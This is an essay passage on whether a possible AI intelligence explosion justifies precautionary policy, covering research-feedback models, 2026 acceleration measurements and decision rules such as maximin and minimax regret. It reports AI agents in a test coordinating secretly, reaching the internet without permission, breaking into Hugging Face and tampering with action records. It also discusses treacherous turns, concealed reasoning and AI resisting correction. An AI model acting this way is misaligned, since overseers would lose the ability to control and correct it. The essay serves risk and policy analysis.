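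MacAskill and Moorhouse reply more directly. If the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and later gains keep shrinking, progress levels off, as Thorstad expects. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that this condition generally holds, and MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from them a roughly even chance of a self-sustaining feedback loop.

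They also argue that fast progress doesn't require such a loop. In 2025, they estimated that AI research effort was on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, as companies bought more chips and ran their models more efficiently. If AI effort can replace human effort, one year of this growth would exceed the 18-fold increase that chipmakers needed over four decades. The comparison is generous to AI, because thinking is only part of research and someone has to keep paying for the chips. Even so, it limits the force of Thorstad's objection. He gives good reasons to doubt that capability would accelerate indefinitely, but the case for caution requires only a few years in which capability rises faster than people can follow.

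It has become much harder in 2026 to deny that AI can do AI research at all, now that the leading companies think they may be close to automating it. Diminishing returns remain a serious objection, and informed people still disagree about how much weight it deserves. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. They agreed that the world needs a sensible plan at either probability.

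Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason to expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a capability and putting it to use. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads at a similar speed, people will have decades to notice problems and adapt.

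Slow diffusion is a plausible account of the wider economy, including hospitals and factories, but it gives little reassurance about the few AI companies where an intelligence explosion could start. Their staff already know how to use AI, and much of their work is software. Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the latest models were "incredibly good" at software engineering in huge numbers of ways. He also said that most of the economy had barely learned to use the models it had, which is consistent with slow diffusion outside the AI companies.

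### Could people keep control, or try again?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that people will lose control of AI. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he says Bostrom conflates the claim that people could do little about a superintelligence that wanted humanity dead with the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce one. Agar says Bostrom's thought experiments support the first claim, but only the second would justify delaying research.

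The distinction is useful, but in the second claim Agar asks for more than Bostrom needs to show. In Agar's own example, people who spray insecticide on a kitchen bench probably don't hate the ants. A superintelligence could likewise kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. To show that this is unlikely, Agar has to show that developers can give AI systems goals compatible with human life.

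Agar thinks everyone should expect the problem of controlling AI to be solved. Some unsolved problems have a visible route to a solution. In 2016 nobody could make an electric car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers had good reason to think that more of the same work would produce one. Other problems, such as how to fetch a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, have no such route. Agar thinks controlling AI is like the battery problem, and he expects progress in AI itself to supply the solution. If he is right, delaying AI would also delay the solution.

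Agar's main reason is that the ability to act comes in degrees. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects early AI agents to be clumsy in the same way. One might kill its operator by cutting off the oxygen to a room, but it would fail to start a nuclear war, because it would have to outwit the people who control the weapons. Its programmers would notice, correct it and try again, with "plenty of opportunities for do overs", much as parents have with children. Later, he expects, a community of AIs would restrain any that misbehaved.

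Irving replied that all the evidence companies have comes from before a "phase shift", his term for the point when a system becomes better than the people who supervise it. To show that good behaviour in one domain may not carry over to another, he described Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Researchers had trained it to answer factual questions without racist remarks, but when they then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

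Sparrow was far weaker than today's models, and Irving grants that models generalise better as they improve. The DeepMind researchers could also correct it, as Agar would have predicted. But Irving argues that the last such failure may be different, because developers may not be able to try again if alignment fails in a system powerful enough to resist correction. They can try again after a failed experiment in raising capability, since it leaves them with a weak model.

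Events since 2016 have partly supported Agar's view. AI agents arrived gradually, developers have had many chances to correct them, and Patel describes current AIs as generally "pretty nice". But two of the safeguards Agar relied on look weaker. He expected programmers to rewrite "offending lines of code", but developers now train their models and cannot trace bad behaviour to a particular line. He also expected people to notice malicious acts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises Irving's essay, Irving thinks AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning with other AIs. He says concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models.

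Agar's idea that AI will solve the problem of controlling AI is now close to an actual plan. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will find the answer during the intelligence explosion. This depends on almost the same condition Good set, because the machine must be docile enough to help before anyone knows how to make it docile.

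Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy go to the opposite extreme from Agar. In an essay for Nautilus, they argue that nobody can control an AI that improves itself, because nobody can fully explain its choices, predict them or check the predictions. They appeal to the precautionary principle and argue that it is not enough for such an AI to be probably safe. But people rely on many things they cannot predict in detail, including other people, so Hunt and Yampolskiy need a stronger argument that an unpredictable AI is uncontrollable. They also recommend a pause, but if control is impossible in principle, no amount of time will make superintelligence safe, and they should argue for never building it.

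Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary caution by users will catch dangerous systems. They argue that a company would not let an AI run anything important until it had proved reliable at lesser tasks. This is a good answer to the story of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces, because an AI that misread instructions so badly would fail early. It is less convincing against what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it no longer has to, because such an AI could have the same record of good behaviour as a trustworthy one.

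### Can the benefits wait?

Irving thinks society could keep learning to use existing models for ten years or more, so stopping all new training would still allow enormous growth. He admits that stronger models would do more, and probably more cheaply. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe supports caution here, because if people need decades to absorb current AI, they lose less by waiting for stronger models.

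In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) doubts that the benefits would still be available after a pause. Wolajacy argues that heavy investment drives current progress and that investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of little investment, and restarting would be hard. Wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

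Irving's point about existing models partly answers the objection, since companies could still earn money from them during a pause. It is unclear whether that would keep investors interested. The objection is also stronger against a complete halt than against a slower pace, under which companies would still have new models to sell. But "available later" is a prediction about politics and finance as well as technology. Bostrom has since considered how long a delay would be worthwhile.

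### From not knowing to holding back

If all four premises are at least plausible, the case for caution rests on comparing two possible mistakes. If developers hold back when no explosion is coming, people get some benefits late, but if developers press on when one is coming, people may lose everything.

Agar thinks this comparison leads people to overreact. He likens developing AI to going for a jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that morning but is still sensible because the benefits outweigh the risk. He expects AI to help with cancer, climate change and poverty, and thinks those benefits justify a low risk of extinction. The analogy fails because joggers risk only their own lives, and because doctors know roughly how often joggers have heart attacks, while nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence.

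Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of Bostrom's argument, tells this story in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He says the physicists could trust their answer because the laws involved were straightforward and fairly well understood. Yudkowsky says much the same about Fermi's reactor. Nobody can do such a calculation for an intelligence explosion, so cautious people and critics disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Cautious people take the lack of a calculation as a reason not to proceed, while critics take it as a reason not to give up large benefits.

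Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic restrictions will do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Limiting powerful AI to a few organisations, for instance, concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning stronger defences and a better ability to recover, because it helps whether or not the pessimists are right. Better computer security would make it harder for criminals to steal and for an AI to escape.

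Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes this, and Irving also wants governments to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Against accidents, crime and even a disaster that killed millions, resilience may be a better investment than slowing down. But if a loss of control can't be reversed, resilience helps only to the extent that it prevents the loss. The case for slowing down as well as strengthening defences therefore depends mostly on how likely the first serious failure is to be irreversible.

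## How much is known about the pace, and how much is enough to act on

Two opposing effects determine how fast AI could improve once it does the research itself. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement takes more work to find. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and others express the balance as a single number, *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, and software includes algorithms, data and training methods. Their model holds the stock of chips constant because building new chip factories takes years.

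### A timetable from one number

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their capability doubles the amount of research they do in a month. To double capability, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The AI systems are also doing research twice as fast by then, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1).

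With *r* = 2, the factor is about 0.71, so each doubling is quicker than the last. With *r* = 0.5, the factor is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, assuming the first takes 12.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
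| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |

Five doublings make software 32 times as capable. That takes less than three years if *r* is 2, and 31 years if *r* is 0.5.

The pattern in the bottom row can't continue forever, because its doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, which is physically impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that the loop could run into diminishing returns even before software reaches its physical limits. So *r* has to fall below 1 eventually, and the practical effect depends on how many fast doublings happen first.

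The early rows and columns also look much alike. The second doubling takes 12 months if *r* is 1 and 10.7 months if *r* is 1.2, and nobody measures AI progress well enough to detect that difference.

### Estimates close to the dividing line

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after AI took over the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The speed-up comes sooner than in the table because the efficiency of AI software already doubles more than once a year. Several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put the gain in algorithmic efficiency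 at between threefold and tenfold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1, which is on the dividing line. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, so each doubling of effort has produced one doubling of efficiency.

The basic model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates two things that *r* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a chip yields on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the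 tasks that still need people, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have their own *r*, which Tadepalli estimates at 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), respectively. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, but that figure is better read as a sign of how little is known than as a forecast. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produces an explosion, and among the fifth with the fastest, 85 percent do. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

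All these figures leave out inputs that more AI researchers might not be able to supply:

- Computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, because researchers can sometimes extrapolate from very small experiments.
- Data. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology it may have to wait for the laboratory.
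- Time. A training run can take three months or more, and a larger research staff still has to wait for it to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some kinds of research, which would cause a "growth spurt" that then stops. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, even a perfect engineer can only double its speed. These are good reasons to expect *r* to fall at some point. But nobody has measured how much any of them would limit progress, so it is unclear whether *r* would fall before or after a dangerous rise in capability.

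### What the measurements of 2026 can show

AI companies can measure some of this internally. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the often-quoted figure that the company's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

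The resulting increase in research is harder to estimate. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues from the eightfold figure that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic achieve, but adds that others at METR disagree. A team can write far more code without finding good ideas much more often. Asking the staff doesn't settle the question either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

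OpenAI has published a measure of results from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The measure, log-perplexity, is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's internal record of log-perplexity and proposed the measure as a yardstick for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

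According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

The ratio of seven overstates how much progress has sped up, because the old rate understates how fast AI was improving before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, which log-perplexity leaves out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found something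 similar in models that anyone can download. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier.

Part of the change may also be an artifact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Even a perfect forecast of log-perplexity would not be enough to predict what the next model can do. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

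The loss record doesn't explain why progress sped up, and a new technique can speed it up without a feedback loop in which AI does research. Epoch AI found that capability had already accelerated on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *METR Time Horizons* similarly reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025.

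For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for the cause of the acceleration by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power and headcount. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

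METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80 percent estimate largely on trust.

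### Faster, or faster and faster?

METR's estimate supports a single doubling of the pace, but an intelligence explosion requires something like a pace that keeps doubling.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the doubling in the pace of AI progress is more significant than it sounds. Growth in computing power drives part of that progress, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. If AI keeps speeding them up as it improves, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence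 within a year.

Cotra's arithmetic is also some reason for comfort. If researchers work ten times as fast but progress has only doubled, then experiments, chips and the growing difficulty of the work have offset most of the gain, and they could offset most of the next one too.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and its engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive, or 9 percent more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, so the true figure was probably lower. They also think it has been rising, and Cotra's much higher estimate of the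 speed-up, if it is right, would support that view.

Forecasts of the next step go beyond these measurements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take about 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate does not include a start date. Gan (2026) bases an economic model on this figure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and calls the model's inputs judgements. According to METR's *Notes*, a simpler model based on the group's work projected in February 2026 that AI research would be 99 percent automated by around 2032, but most of this year's evidence came after that projection.

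Surveys have also become outdated quickly. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, whether growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Little more than a year later, METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. That is a different measure, but both groups would probably give higher numbers now. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark knows the work from inside but, like everyone else, has no experience of an intelligence explosion on which to base an estimate.

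### When a possibility is worth acting on

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but the evidence is roughly balanced on whether this process will become self-reinforcing. Is that enough to meet the knowledge condition of a precautionary principle?

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes about risk, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that rests only on the fact that something could happen. He doesn't dismiss such arguments, because with a new technology people may have little else to go on. But anyone can construct one for or against almost anything, so he tests them for symmetry. The possibilities cancel out if the action could just as plausibly have the opposite effect, or if the alternative could just as plausibly cause the same harm.

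The claim that a superintelligence might kill everyone fails the first test on its own, because a superintelligence might also stop a deadly pandemic. It may also fail the second, because a careless company might build the same system if the careful ones stop. To pass both tests, an advocate of caution needs a reason to think one possibility is more credible than the competing one.

Such reasons now exist for some parts of the argument. The feedback loop has a known mechanism, and researchers have measured parts of it. There is also evidence that developers can lose track of what their systems do. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to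 tamper with records of their actions.

Under Resnik's standard, a close precedent can make a threat plausible, so that incident is some evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but thinks that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. That worry is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. The incident is a precedent for AI agents escaping their limits, but only a distant one for people never regaining control, and evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't make it a closer one.

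So the evidence may be enough to justify some remedies but not others. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how far they have automated their research and how fast their algorithms improve, with independent auditors checking the reports. Randall asks for less evidence for such rules because they cost little and produce information. The reports could also reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would alone resolve 45 percent of it, and companies keep much of the relevant data secret.

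The plausibility of an explosion is enough to justify those rules. Someone who wants to stop all frontier development needs more, including evidence that people would lose control and could not get it back.

### Thresholds and the evidence dilemma

One way to decide how much evidence is enough is to fix a threshold in advance. Anthropic has done this in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

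This is about as precise as a knowledge condition gets, and it is still hard to apply. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves room for the true figure to be well below the threshold or well above it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets it, and a company has reasons to interpret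 it in its own favour.

This problem is an instance of Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. In the feedback model, if *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the six-month doubling ends in month 27. A cautious regulator who waits until then, so that the acceleration is unmistakable, has a little over nine months before three more doublings make the software eight times as capable again. Few governments could pass a law and build an agency to enforce it in that time.

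If *r* is 0.5, the same regulator loses nothing by waiting, and acting early would restrict a technology that was slowing down anyway. The choice is hardest when the two cases look alike at the start, as they might while people still do much of the research and new chips keep arriving.

The usual compromise is for governments to write the rules, train the inspectors and agree on the measurements now, and to make expensive restrictions depend on what the measurements later show. Chan and colleagues recommend this because an explosion in AI capability would move faster than normal policymaking. It works only if the measurements give enough warning and the people who hold them share them. Anthropic's redactions suggest it will take a law to ensure that sharing.

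### Can such unreliable probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count and no theory from which to calculate a probability, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A forecaster's record on elections and wars does not show whether they can predict extinction, because nobody could ever score enough extinction predictions to test that skill.

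In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The participants debated for months but hardly changed their estimates.

Doing nothing also depends on a judgement. A government that lets companies advance AI rapidly is acting as if the danger is small enough to accept, and it has no better data for that view than the pessimists have for theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience helps however likely the danger is, but that doesn't settle whether to impose a costly restriction, which someone still has to decide.

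A second reply is that precautionary principles don't need a numerical probability. Resnik's plausibility standard doesn't specify one. This avoids the objection when people are deciding whether to take a threat seriously. But the objection applies again when they decide how much to give up for protection, since a plausible threat could justify giving up 1 percent of a country's income or 20 percent.

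A poor estimate can still be useful if every credible value leads to the same choice. In the invented example near the start, delay shrinks a benefit of 100 to 90 and removes two fifths of the danger of losing 1,000, so it is better if the chance of disaster is above about 2.2 percent. People whose estimates range from 3 to 30 percent can therefore agree to delay without settling on a figure. With the same payoffs, the tournament's two medians lead to different choices, since delay is better at the experts' 3 percent and going ahead is better at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

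## Choosing when probabilities cannot be trusted

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of them. An invented example shows how much the choices these rules lead to can differ.

Suppose a government can let AI companies race, make them slow down, or stop frontier development. It doesn't know whether further development would lead to a dangerous explosion, a beneficial one, or none. The table gives the value of each outcome, with stopping set to zero. Slowing down is assumed to prevent most of the damage from a dangerous explosion but give up some of the benefit of a beneficial one.

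| | Dangerous explosion | Beneficial explosion | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −100 | 20 | 5 |
| Slow | −10 | 15 | 4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Three rules for one choice

Under maximin, the government compares only the worst outcome of each option, which is −100 for racing, −10 for slowing and 0 for stopping, so it stops. It would still stop if racing's worst outcome were −1 and its best were a million.

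Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight. If the explosion is dangerous, the best choice was to stop, so racing has a regret of 0 − (−100) = 100. If the explosion is beneficial, the best choice was to race, so stopping has a regret of 20 − 0 = 20.

| | Dangerous explosion | Beneficial explosion | No explosion | Largest regret |
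|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Stop | 0 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Slowing down has the smallest maximum regret, so a government that follows this rule slows down.

To use expected value, the government has to assume some probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous explosion, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two columns. The expected values are:

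- Race: −100*p* + (20 + 5)(1 − *p*)/2 = 12.5 − 112.5*p*
- Slow: −10*p* + (15 + 4)(1 − *p*)/2 = 9.5 − 19.5*p*
- Stop: 0

Racing and slowing are equally good when 93*p* = 3, so *p* is about 3 percent. Slowing and stopping are equally good when 19.5*p* = 9.5, so *p* is about 49 percent. Racing is therefore best below 3 percent, slowing between 3 and 49 percent, and stopping above that.

All these answers depend on the payoffs. The next table changes a few of them and leaves the rest alone.

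| Change | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop | Slow | Race below 3%, stop above 49% |
| Slowing prevents less damage (−30 instead of −10) | Stop | Stop | Race below 4%, stop above 24% |
| The danger is ten times as bad (−1,000 and −100) | Stop | Stop | Race below 0.3%, stop above 9% |
| A good explosion is worth 25 times as much (500 and 375) | Stop | Race | Race below 41%, stop above 95% |

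Minimax regret can therefore support any of the three policies. Someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence can use it to argue for racing, even though it sounds like a cautious rule. Maximin selects stopping in every row because it ignores benefits and the table makes stopping perfectly safe. If stopping led to a loss of 15 in the dangerous case, perhaps because another country built the system anyway, a government following maximin would slow down instead.

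Philosophers disagree about which of these rules better captures precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in any case would harm animals that drink the water. Losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of inaction is −12. Minimax regret favors treatment, because people could regret treating the lake by at most 5 and leaving it alone by at most 7. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. AI safety measures raise the same problem, since an expensive measure that might not work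 can look bad under maximin even when it is the only chance of preventing a disaster.

Minimax regret also has a technical flaw, which is that adding an option the government doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the government considers a crash programme of defences against AI, worth 15 if the explosion is dangerous and −5 otherwise. The largest regrets become 115 for racing, 25 for slowing, 20 for stopping and 25 for the defences. The government now stops, but would slow down if the defences were removed. This violates the condition that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed, which Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls perhaps the most central condition for choice rules.

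### When the worst case should decide

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to maximin in 1975. In his example, someone who lives in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago. They would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin they must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

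Defenders of maximin can answer that airlines know roughly how often planes crash, so the traveller has no need of a rule that ignores probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed this answer in 2006, using three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
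- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes his illustration, in which one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the shooting is, an extra $50 is a poor reason to risk it.

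An intelligence explosion roughly fits the condition about probabilities, and extinction is certainly an unacceptable outcome. The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Stopping at the frontier would guarantee something like present AI, but going further could bring cures for diseases that now kill millions of people a year, and people with those diseases would not consider a cure a minor gain.

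One way to defend using maximin here is to follow Jonathan Aldred, who interprets the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction could be such an outcome, but anyone who takes this view has to refuse every benefit that comes with a realistic chance of extinction, even a tiny one. Another defence is that most of the benefits can be had later, which makes the gains from going ahead now smaller.

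Gardiner's reasoning works better as an argument for slowing down than for stopping. In the original table, racing is at most 5 units better than slowing, but can be 90 units worse. Stopping avoids a loss of 10 units, but can give up as much as 15 compared with slowing. A person who cares little about the extra 5 units from racing may care a lot about the 15 given up by stopping.

Sunstein describes a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", under which governments would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks whose probability nobody can estimate. He thinks it could apply to AI, but warns that eliminating the worst case may be very expensive, eliminate "miracles" too, and create uncertain risks of its own. In his earlier article *Maximin*, he concludes that the maximin rule is generally a bad idea for regulators because it tends to reduce well-being, and he defends it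 only under special conditions.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, is more confident, describing AI as "a prime example" of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. He cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. If policymakers trust that figure even roughly, they hardly need maximin, because at 10 percent slowing down already has the highest expected value in the original table. Strict maximin would also call for much more than California's SB 1047, the measure Tokson was defending, which he described as imposing basic safety requirements.

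Some critics think maximin is unnecessary even when people know nothing about the probabilities. Greg Bognar argues that treating every outcome as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same results wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. In the original table, equal probabilities give expected values of −25 for racing, 3 for slowing and 0 for stopping, so the government should slow down.

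The difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose someone divides the dangerous explosion into three cases: AI takes over, a small group seizes power with AI, or new weapons kill everyone. With five equally likely cases, slowing has an expected value of (−10 − 10 − 10 + 15 + 4)/5 = −2.2, so stopping is now better, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Sunstein similarly calls the assumption of equal probabilities arbitrary, because people who have no information about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

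### Using a range of estimates

People are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. Sunstein uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases where they know only that a probability lies between two limits. A government may then be able to choose without a precise estimate. In the original table, slowing down is the best option for any chance of danger between about 5.3 and 28.6 percent, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between a beneficial explosion and no explosion.

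When estimates in the range favour different options, the government needs a further rule, and Stewart discusses two. With E-admissibility, the government keeps every option that is best under at least one credible set of probabilities. With Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), it finds each option's lowest expected value across those sets and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose credible estimates of the danger run from 1 to 10 percent, with the rest again split equally. The expected value of racing is 11.4 at 1 percent and 1.3 at 10 percent. For slowing it is 9.3 and 7.6, and for stopping it is always 0. Racing and slowing are both E-admissible because each is the best option somewhere in the range, while stopping is never the best. Under Γ-maximin the government slows down, because slowing has the highest minimum expected value, 7.6. If the range ran up to 60 percent, that minimum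 would fall to −2.2, and the government would stop.

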